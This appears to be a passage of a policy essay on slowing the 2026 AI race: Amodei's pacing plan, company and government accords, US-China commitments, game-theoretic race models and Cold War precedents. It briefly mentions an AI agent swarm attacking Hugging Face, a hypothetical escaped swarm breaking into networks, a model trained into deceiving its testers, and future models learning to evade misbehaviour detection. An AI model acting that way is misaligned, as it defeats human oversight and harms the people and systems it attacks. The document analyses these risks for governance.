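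Four days later Dario Amodei published his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He still thought the pause people had proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

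The plan had three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company would give outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
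- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The steps after the evaluators depended on other parties. Amodei warned that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. He also wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against theft, so that American companies could slow down and still keep their lead.

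*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's proposal. Martin notes that Altman also said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. The delay was a sacrifice if the company needed the money.

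The agreement was surprising because the four have feuded for years. But they hadn't settled how much they would slow down, how anyone would measure it or when it would start, so nobody could show that any of them had broken it. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the companies could in theory slow work on their own models at any time. They waited for each other because much of their progress had come from competing.

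### Resistance in Washington and the courts

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He blamed "negative forces" for raising concerns about "things that won't happen", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. His ally David Sacks told the executives to stop presenting their proposal as "purely altruistic". Some Democrats wanted to go further than the companies had proposed, and Representative Ro Khanna called for a full pause on self-improving AI.

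Critics of the industry also distrusted the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, and rejects the idea that anything about AI's future is inevitable. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. He objects to letting the companies police themselves. That objection doesn't support fatalism, because a regulator could slow the companies without trusting any of them.

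A lawsuit filed on 18 September, six days after the essay, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm their paying customers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

American antitrust law is a serious obstacle to such agreements even if the suit fails. Competitors generally may not agree to produce less or to make their products worse, and a company that loses a private suit pays three times the damage. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, and the court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

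Companies have several legal ways to slow down despite antitrust law. They may slow down separately, even if each knows what the others are doing, as long as they haven't agreed to it. They may lobby the government together for a rule that binds them all. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that keep to them a defence against antitrust suits. The law therefore obstructs a private deal far more than a public one, but companies can't easily make the deal they need while the president opposes it.

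### How the plan looked from China

Chinese commentators saw the plan as an attempt to hold China back. Qi quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who thought the Americans had grown nervous because Chinese models were improving so fast. "No company will actually slow down," Ma said. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only make it harder to govern AI well.

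Their suspicion is understandable. Under Amodei's plan, China would join a slowdown while the United States made it harder for China to buy chips, and one of the plan's stated aims was to preserve the American lead. Churchill's 1912 proposal for a naval holiday had the same weakness, since it would have left Britain ahead.

Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 because its leaders knew they couldn't win a building race. China's leaders may not feel so outmatched. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the overall gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. But China is short of chips, which might make a limit on computing power attractive if it applied equally to both countries. Amodei hadn't offered such a limit, and he told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China refused to slow down.

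### The White House accord

Two weeks after dismissing the companies' fears, Trump invited their leaders to the White House. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signers. The companies promised several layers of oversight for their most advanced systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board supervision among them.

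The accord sets no limit on the pace of AI development. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?* that the accord creates no legally binding rules, though Open Magazine reports that the administration was considering whether to make it binding.

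Still, audits are more specific than a wish to slow down, and outsiders can see whether a company has hired auditors and given them access. The accord also gave the companies a way to work together that the president had approved.

The September plan has progressed furthest on evaluators. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

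These arrangements partly remove the fear of what inspectors might learn, which has ruined many arms control talks. METR doesn't build models that compete with OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and it now has people inside both companies. If the two ever agree on a limit, an evaluator they have both already let in could check it. For now, the evaluators can report only on promises each company has made separately.

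### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed a training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision.

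Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought such moves made the announcement more than a delay. That seems right, because those employees could otherwise have spent the six weeks preparing for a faster start in January.

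Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That autumn's releases support his view that the race is close. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November.

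Those releases also show how little the public would notice. The postponed model was not going to be released this autumn anyway, and customers can still use everything Anthropic already sells. The postponement will hurt Anthropic later, if a competitor's next model is ready first.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) makes the sacrifice look bigger. METR used published figures for the loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. It calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If Anthropic's pretraining has sped up as much, the company now makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in 42. But safety researchers still get only six weeks, so unless their work has also become seven times faster, a delay of fixed length helps them less and less as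 AI speeds up.

The delay is specific, and breaking it would embarrass Anthropic. The company announced it less than two weeks after selling shares to the public, and a listed company that lied about its main product would invite lawsuits from investors. METR's staff may also be able to see whether training has started. But Anthropic made the promise to nobody in particular and asked for nothing in exchange, so this is restraint rather than an agreement. It bears on step 4, the claim that holding back alone only changes who is first. It is too early to judge the result, though Ma Jihua was wrong to predict that no company would slow down at all.

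In the same essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large, and companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the hopeful part of this argument without defending it.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

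*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay also proposes a law. The law would require testing by the government or by organisations it licenses, and would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

His most specific proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and would let a regulator extend the wait. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) explains that the aim is to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI designs its successors, and they design theirs, with no people involved. Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026).

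A wait caps the number of generations in a year, however quickly AI learns to build its successors. If each generation must wait *w* days before helping with the next, there can be at most 365/*w* generations:

| Wait | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

Today's companies take months to train a major new model, so a 14-day wait before using it for research hardly slows them. The wait would matter a great deal if the whole cycle shrank to a few days. Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, and the wait doesn't limit how much more capable each new model can be. A company could also argue about whether a model is "significantly" more capable. But an inspector with access to a company's computers could check when it finished training a model and when it first used that model for research, without having to judge how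 dangerous the model is.

OpenAI replied within hours with two safety principles for the whole industry, in a statement signed by Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company. The public reception was unkind to both companies. InfoQ took its title, roughly "I really hope Google crushes them", from a comment under Amodei's post. Another commenter accused the two companies of using a panic to become protected monopolies before they had to compete with Google, open-source models or China. The accusation deserves consideration, because rules that cost a large company little can ruin a small one. It applies less to a waiting period for the most capable models than to a requirement that everyone hold a licence.

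### Agreeing on a speedometer

Companies that want to limit how fast AI improves need a way to measure it. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that by early December OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but disagreed about how to measure this and when to slow down.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that the industry use perplexity. Suppose a text consists of *N* pieces, and a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the piece that actually comes next at position *i*. Its perplexity on the text is

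exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. If that probability rises to one third, perplexity falls to 3. Perplexity changes smoothly, and researchers can calculate it before a model has learned to do anything useful or harmful, so it could give early warning.

Perplexity has drawbacks as a basis for a limit. It measures how well a model predicts text, and two models with the same score may differ greatly in what they can do after further training. The score also depends on which text is used. OpenAI measured its own models on its own code, which it is unlikely to share with Anthropic. A public text wouldn't work either, because a company could train on it to improve its score, or avoid training on similar text to make its progress look slower than it is. An evaluator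 working inside both companies might solve this by testing both companies' models on a text it keeps secret.

Even with a perfect measure, someone would still have to decide where to set the limit. Amodei's waiting period would apply to any big improvement, however safe the model seemed. A rule based on perplexity would need a threshold, such as a maximum rate of decline, which would require a judgment about what rate is dangerous. After scientists agreed in 1958 on how to detect nuclear tests, the superpowers took five more years to agree on which ones to ban. Sharing data does at least make it harder for each company to convince itself that the other is about to leap ahead.

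### Washington and Beijing

Governments have agreed on less than the companies have. The United States and China have made several statements about AI since 2024, some of which are known only from one side's account.

| Promise | Whose account | Specific? | Could the other side check? | Costly to break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide whether to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Both | Yes | No | Not by itself |
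| A regular dialogue on AI (September 2026) | American announcement | About talking, not limits | Yes | Slightly |
| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | American announcement | Partly | Only after an incident comes to light | Slightly |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump's remarks | No | No | No |
| AI "always under human control" (November 2026) | China's account | No | No | No |
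| People take part in military decisions made with AI (November 2026) | Remarks by the US Treasury secretary | Partly | Hardly | No |

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine. It doesn't cover AI that detects attacks or recommends a response. During the false alarm of 1979, American officers could consult radars. But a president with only a few minutes to act and only an AI's warning to go on would still technically be making the decision, so neither country would have broken the promise.

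The dialogue and the incident channel resulted from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Amodei welcomed them in his second essay. The channel could be useful in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and broke into Chinese networks, the US government would want to explain quickly that it hadn't ordered the attack, and the Chinese government would want to know how to stop it.

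But a channel works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart. The American and Soviet navies had more success with a 1972 agreement to prevent collisions and provocations at sea, which set exact rules for manoeuvres and signals. Officers from both navies met every year to review the incidents. An AI channel would probably need something similar, with a list of what each country must report and regular meetings at which the other can complain.

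Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more definite. He said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement.

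If Bessent was right, this would extend the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to all weapons, a large step. But China can't be embarrassed for breaking a promise that only an American official has described. Stating a commitment clearly in public matters more than signing it. Bush and Gorbachev had no treaty for their 1991 withdrawals, but each announced which weapons he meant. Trump and Xi have announced nothing that either could act on immediately.

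### The Paris Call

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

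The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call. An agreement can start without the most important rivals if it gives them a reason to join later, as the ozone treaty did by restricting trade with countries that hadn't joined. Google loses nothing by staying out, and it can still release models to the signers' customers.

The promise to share alerts is the most useful part. If a signer hid a serious incident and the public later learned of it, the other signers would know that the signer had broken its promise, though they have set no penalty. The promise about testing is much weaker, because each signer can decide when testing is appropriate. OpenAI and Anthropic were already bringing in outside evaluators, so signing added little to what they were doing.

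## Whether safety work is futile while the race continues

Outside evaluators, audits and shared alerts may make AI safer, but they don't stop anyone from racing. According to step 5 of the fatalist argument, that makes them futile. If the first four steps are true, companies and countries will keep racing whatever anyone does. Safety work would then be futile if competition left no room for it, or if the safety work that racers still did made no difference. Economists and political scientists have examined both possibilities with models. Some evidence also comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union took steps to make their rivalry safer while they went on building weapons.

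### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

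A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, but if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing, which costs it ε/*n* on average. The gain equals the cost when

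*s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

If two teams have *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses *s* = 1/2. Competition has halved their precautions, but the remaining half still prevents a disaster 50 per cent of the time. The teams take these precautions voluntarily, because each wants its AI to work if it wins.

The results are different if teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the more capable it is. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its precautions depend on its lead over the second team.

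| What a team knows | Safety it chooses (at most 1) | Chance of disaster if μ is small | Chance of disaster if μ is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*) | 0 |
| Its own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − μ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* for the winner | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) |

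Here "small" means below *en* in the first row, below *en* − *e* + 1 in the second and below *e* in the third.

### What changes the risk

The next table starts from the two-team case and changes one thing at a time.

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
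| Half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Safety half as costly (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

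In the model, giving teams more information increases the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, all take the same moderate precautions. Once they know more, weak teams cut safety in the hope of catching up, or a leader cuts it to stay ahead of a close rival. If this were true of real AI companies, the data that OpenAI and Anthropic now share about their progress could be dangerous.

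The last row matters most for step 5. Armstrong and colleagues thought that μ depended mostly on the technology, so people could do little about it except favour kinds of AI for which cutting corners gains little. But *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. On this reading, safety research can change μ. Halving the speed a team loses for any given level of safety has the same effect as doubling μ. The risk then falls in all three columns because each team chooses more safety, even though the teams are as selfish and hostile as before.

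The fatalist is nearly right in one version of the model's race. As μ approaches 0, skill hardly matters and the winner is whoever cuts the most corners, so the teams take almost no precautions. With two ignorant teams and μ at 0.02, the chance of disaster is 99 per cent, and halving the amount that precautions slow a team only reduces it to 98. So to argue that safety work is futile, the fatalist has to claim both that teams are racing and that, with this technology, precautions slow a team by far more than skill can make up for.

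### When rivals can see each other and respond

Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and can't react to each other. Later models get different results, especially about information.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that learning about a rival's capabilities can have opposite effects. Countries that discover they are closely matched compete harder, while one that discovers it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. The 2024 version, *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024), adds that a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. More information would have helped during the supposed missile gap, for example.

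Whether a country that is behind takes risks also depends on how hostile and how capable it is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The danger comes from a laggard that is both capable and very hostile. Experimental evidence is limited, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their attitudes to risk didn't fully explain their choices. The players had far less at stake than a real company or country would, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

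*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Armstrong and colleagues about information. In its model, two companies develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Going further raises a company's profits but risks a disaster that would wipe out both companies' profits. Suppose another month of development would raise a company's profits by 2 per cent if its rival stood still, but carry a 3 per cent chance of disaster. Each company then wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by this point, because the first to stop knows that the other will notice and follow. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain.

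The difference is that Armstrong's teams can use the information only to decide how much to skimp on safety, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can use it to stop together. Openness can still backfire in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If each company is only moderately confident that the other is rational, faster detection may tempt both to wait for the other to stop first. This contrast between the models is a reason for evaluators inside AI companies to quickly report whether a company has slowed down, and perhaps to be more careful about reporting exactly how far ahead it is.

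### How much of the gain a race takes back

A fatalist might say that racers will respond to safer AI by going faster, as some drivers do when their cars get better brakes. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how large this effect could be. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. A company that speeds up is more likely to win a commercial prize but counts only a third of the danger it adds, because it ignores its rivals' losses. Gan starts from a scenario in which racing at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, an assumption borrowed from a worked example.

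In Gan's model, if safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive and the companies don't change their speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 per cent. But the companies do speed up, which cancels about a quarter of that reduction and leaves the chance at 66 per cent. If safety research becomes twice as productive, the chance falls to 44 per cent, when it would have been 32 at the old speed. Across the improvements that Gan tried, speeding up cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk, and it would have to cancel all of it for safety work to be futile.

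Safety work is still a poor substitute for slowing down. If every company spends 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, racing ends in catastrophe 54 per cent of the time. If a rule also makes them all slow to the pace that is best for them as a group, the figure falls to 4 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House accord's audits could reduce the risk but wouldn't slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by speeding up.

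Another of Gan's results counts against step 4. If one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each company creates its own share of the danger. If the first company to reach superintelligence created all the danger, one company's restraint would achieve less.

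Competition can even increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies businesses that buy the same AI model and compete for customers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. Each business loses money when its chatbot makes mistakes, so competition generally makes them spend more on preventing mistakes than would maximize the industry's profits. The company that supplies the model may spend too little, because it doesn't collect the full benefit. This mechanism is weakest for catastrophic risks, which Tsoy deliberately leaves out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to prevent harm that falls on outsiders or is hard to trace. It also finds little evidence on how well companies' voluntary safety measures work in the long run, so nobody can yet check economic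 models like Tsoy's against experience.

A better argument for futility than the one about brakes is that safety might be all or nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an AI is safe only if its capabilities are below the level that current safety research can handle. Racing leaves researchers less time at each level of capability, so they know less when AI reaches the next one. If their research is still far short of what superintelligence requires when someone builds it, all their work may achieve nothing.

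But nobody knows how much work is enough. Suppose it is equally likely to be any amount up to ten years' worth, and the race leaves time for four. The chance of success is then 40 per cent, and fitting in one more year's worth raises it to 50. The work would be futile only if people knew that the amount needed could not be done in time, and step 5 gives no reason to think so. Carlsmith's model does support the more modest point that safety research is worth more to a company that can stop when the research shows that it should.

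### Trading knowledge for restraint

Rivals who won't stop racing might still make a trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one line of work, such as trying to build superintelligence, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken, and the laggard gets useful technology it would otherwise have had to develop. Both are safer because fewer people are doing the dangerous work.

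If the leader offers to pay the laggard to stop, the laggard may refuse and keep racing, because it would fall further behind every year and the leader could stop paying once the laggard was no longer a threat. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal. For the same reason, neither country needs to be able to check perfectly what the other is doing.

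If the prize for winning is large, the pact works only when the gap between the two countries is moderate. A country that has almost caught up would rather try to win, and one that is far ahead has no reason to share anything.

The gap between American and Chinese AI may not be the right size for an agreement. The best Chinese models are close enough to the American ones that China might prefer to compete, though its shortage of chips worsens its longer-term prospects. Chinese companies have also used fraudulent accounts to learn a great deal from American models, which gives China less reason to make concessions in exchange for that knowledge.

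The precedent is nuclear energy. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers help other countries use atomic energy for electricity, medicine and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote this and carry out inspections. At first, countries that accepted help promised only not to make weapons with what they had received. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, they agreed to give up nuclear weapons altogether in exchange for help.

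Far fewer countries built bombs than Kennedy had feared, but India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, with heavy water from the United States. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, although members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to. So civilian help can be dangerous, and whether it is worth giving depends on the recipient's promise not to build weapons.

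A leader in AI would find it harder to choose what to give. A hospital can use radioactive isotopes without learning how to build a bomb, but a model that is good at medical research may also be good at designing germs. The leader could sell access to its models without handing them over, but it could then cut off that access, leaving the laggard without the protection that makes the pact work.

### Safety measures between Cold War rivals

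The superpowers also adopted several safety measures that didn't require either to give up the competition.

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Kennedy, and Khrushchev broadcast a later one on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It was a pair of teleprinters rather than a red telephone, so that leaders would have time to think and translators wouldn't have to improvise. The messages needed encryption, but neither country wanted the other to learn about its codes, so they used a machine that anyone could buy from a Norwegian company, with random keys that each country supplied.

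Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and told Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Without the message, the Soviets might have thought the United States was joining the war. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop fighting. The hotline made it easier to explain an action that looked like an attack, even though it didn't make the superpowers friendlier or reduce their arsenals. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September could help in the same way.

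The United States was also surprisingly open about how it locked its nuclear weapons. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use one without a code from their superiors. That December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. A lock makes a bomb harder to steal or misuse without making it more powerful, so the Americans gave away little by explaining the idea. In 1971 both countries formally promised to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use.

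How much the openness achieved is unclear. The Soviet Union put locks on its weapons, but its leaders distrusted their own officers and would probably have wanted them anyway. Safeguards can also be installed but not used. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the American air force set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 because it worried that real codes would delay a launch. The air force later denied this. If Blair was right, competitive pressure defeated a safety measure that had already been paid for.

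The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and often tried to force each other off course. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships two days in a row. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The agreement required crews to keep their distance and not to aim their guns at each other in mock attacks.

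Serious incidents became much less common after the agreement, even though the Soviet navy was growing. In October 1973, during another Arab-Israeli war, about 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision. The agreement didn't cover submerged submarines, which kept colliding, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. But it worked well enough for both navies to keep it through some of the worst years of the Cold War, and each captain could obey it without weakening his navy.

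The largest of these efforts came at the very end, in 1991, when Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to spend up to $400 million of the defence budget on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Over the next two decades the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up the Soviet weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for some 20 bombs, out of Kazakhstan.

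Nunn-Lugar achieved the most but is the weakest precedent for a race, because the Soviet Union was collapsing when it began and Russia badly needed the money. Some critics in Congress objected that American aid would let Russia spend its own money on new weapons. Russia did deploy a new intercontinental missile, the Topol-M, from 1997. Congress kept funding the program because a stolen warhead would have endangered Americans more than a few more missiles under Moscow's control. Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014, the year it seized Crimea.

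### What AI rivals could share

A safety measure is easiest to share with a rival if it prevents a disaster without making the rival stronger. The nuclear locks are a good example, and some AI safety work is similar. The ratings in this table are rough.

| What a company or country could share | Would it improve a rival's AI? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of accidents and near misses | Hardly | Criminals could exploit the weaknesses they describe |
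| Tests for dangerous abilities | A little | Developers could train a model to pass them |
| Ways to protect models from theft | Hardly | The rival's projects become harder to spy on |
| Ways to catch AI agents misbehaving | Somewhat, since customers give more work to agents they trust | Future models could learn how to avoid detection |
| Ways to train models to follow instructions | A lot | The same methods make better products |

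Accident reports are probably the best place to start. A company could report that a certain kind of training had taught a model to deceive its testers, and explain how it noticed, without publishing the rest of its training methods. Its rivals would then know what to look for. The report might embarrass the company but would otherwise do it little harm, and the company would be safer if its rivals avoided the same mistake.

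Protecting AI models from theft keeps dangerous ones away from criminals, but governments that use spies to check on each other might find it harder to tell whether a rival was about to build superintelligence.

Sharing capabilities research as well as safety research might slow the race further. In Gan's model, if every company published its capabilities discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But the model leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the discoveries too, and people who want to use powerful AI to hurt others. Both problems are smaller when companies share only safety research, although that doesn't remove the reward for being first.

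### When safety research speeds up the race

Some people who worry about AI raise a more serious objection, that safety research can speed up the race. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers concerned about safety did much of the early work. The method then helped turn language models into products that ordinary people wanted to use, including ChatGPT, which set off the current rush of investment. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, replied in 2023 that others would soon have developed it anyway and that the experience was valuable for later safety work. He may be right, but the example is still a fair warning about the last row of the table.

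Safety research could also lead rivals to start a race they would otherwise have avoided. In the earlier game, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds about 7 per cent. If research cut that chance from 10 per cent to 5, two countries that had held back might both start racing, and the danger would rise from zero to at least 5 per cent. A fatalist can't use this argument, though, because according to step 2 the rival is already racing. If both countries will race regardless, the research halves the danger.

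People who still hope for restraint should take the objection more seriously, and it matters what kind of safety research they support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of that maximum. There is no danger until the leading company gets ahead of the safety research. Suppose that if both companies race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year, and that once they are ahead of safety they face a constant yearly risk of disaster. They both do better by keeping pace with the safety research than by racing if that risk is greater than

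(1 − *g*) × 10 per cent

The risk has to exceed 5 per cent a year if safety research moves at half the maximum speed, but only 2 per cent a year if it moves at 80 per cent of the maximum, because the companies give up less by waiting for it.

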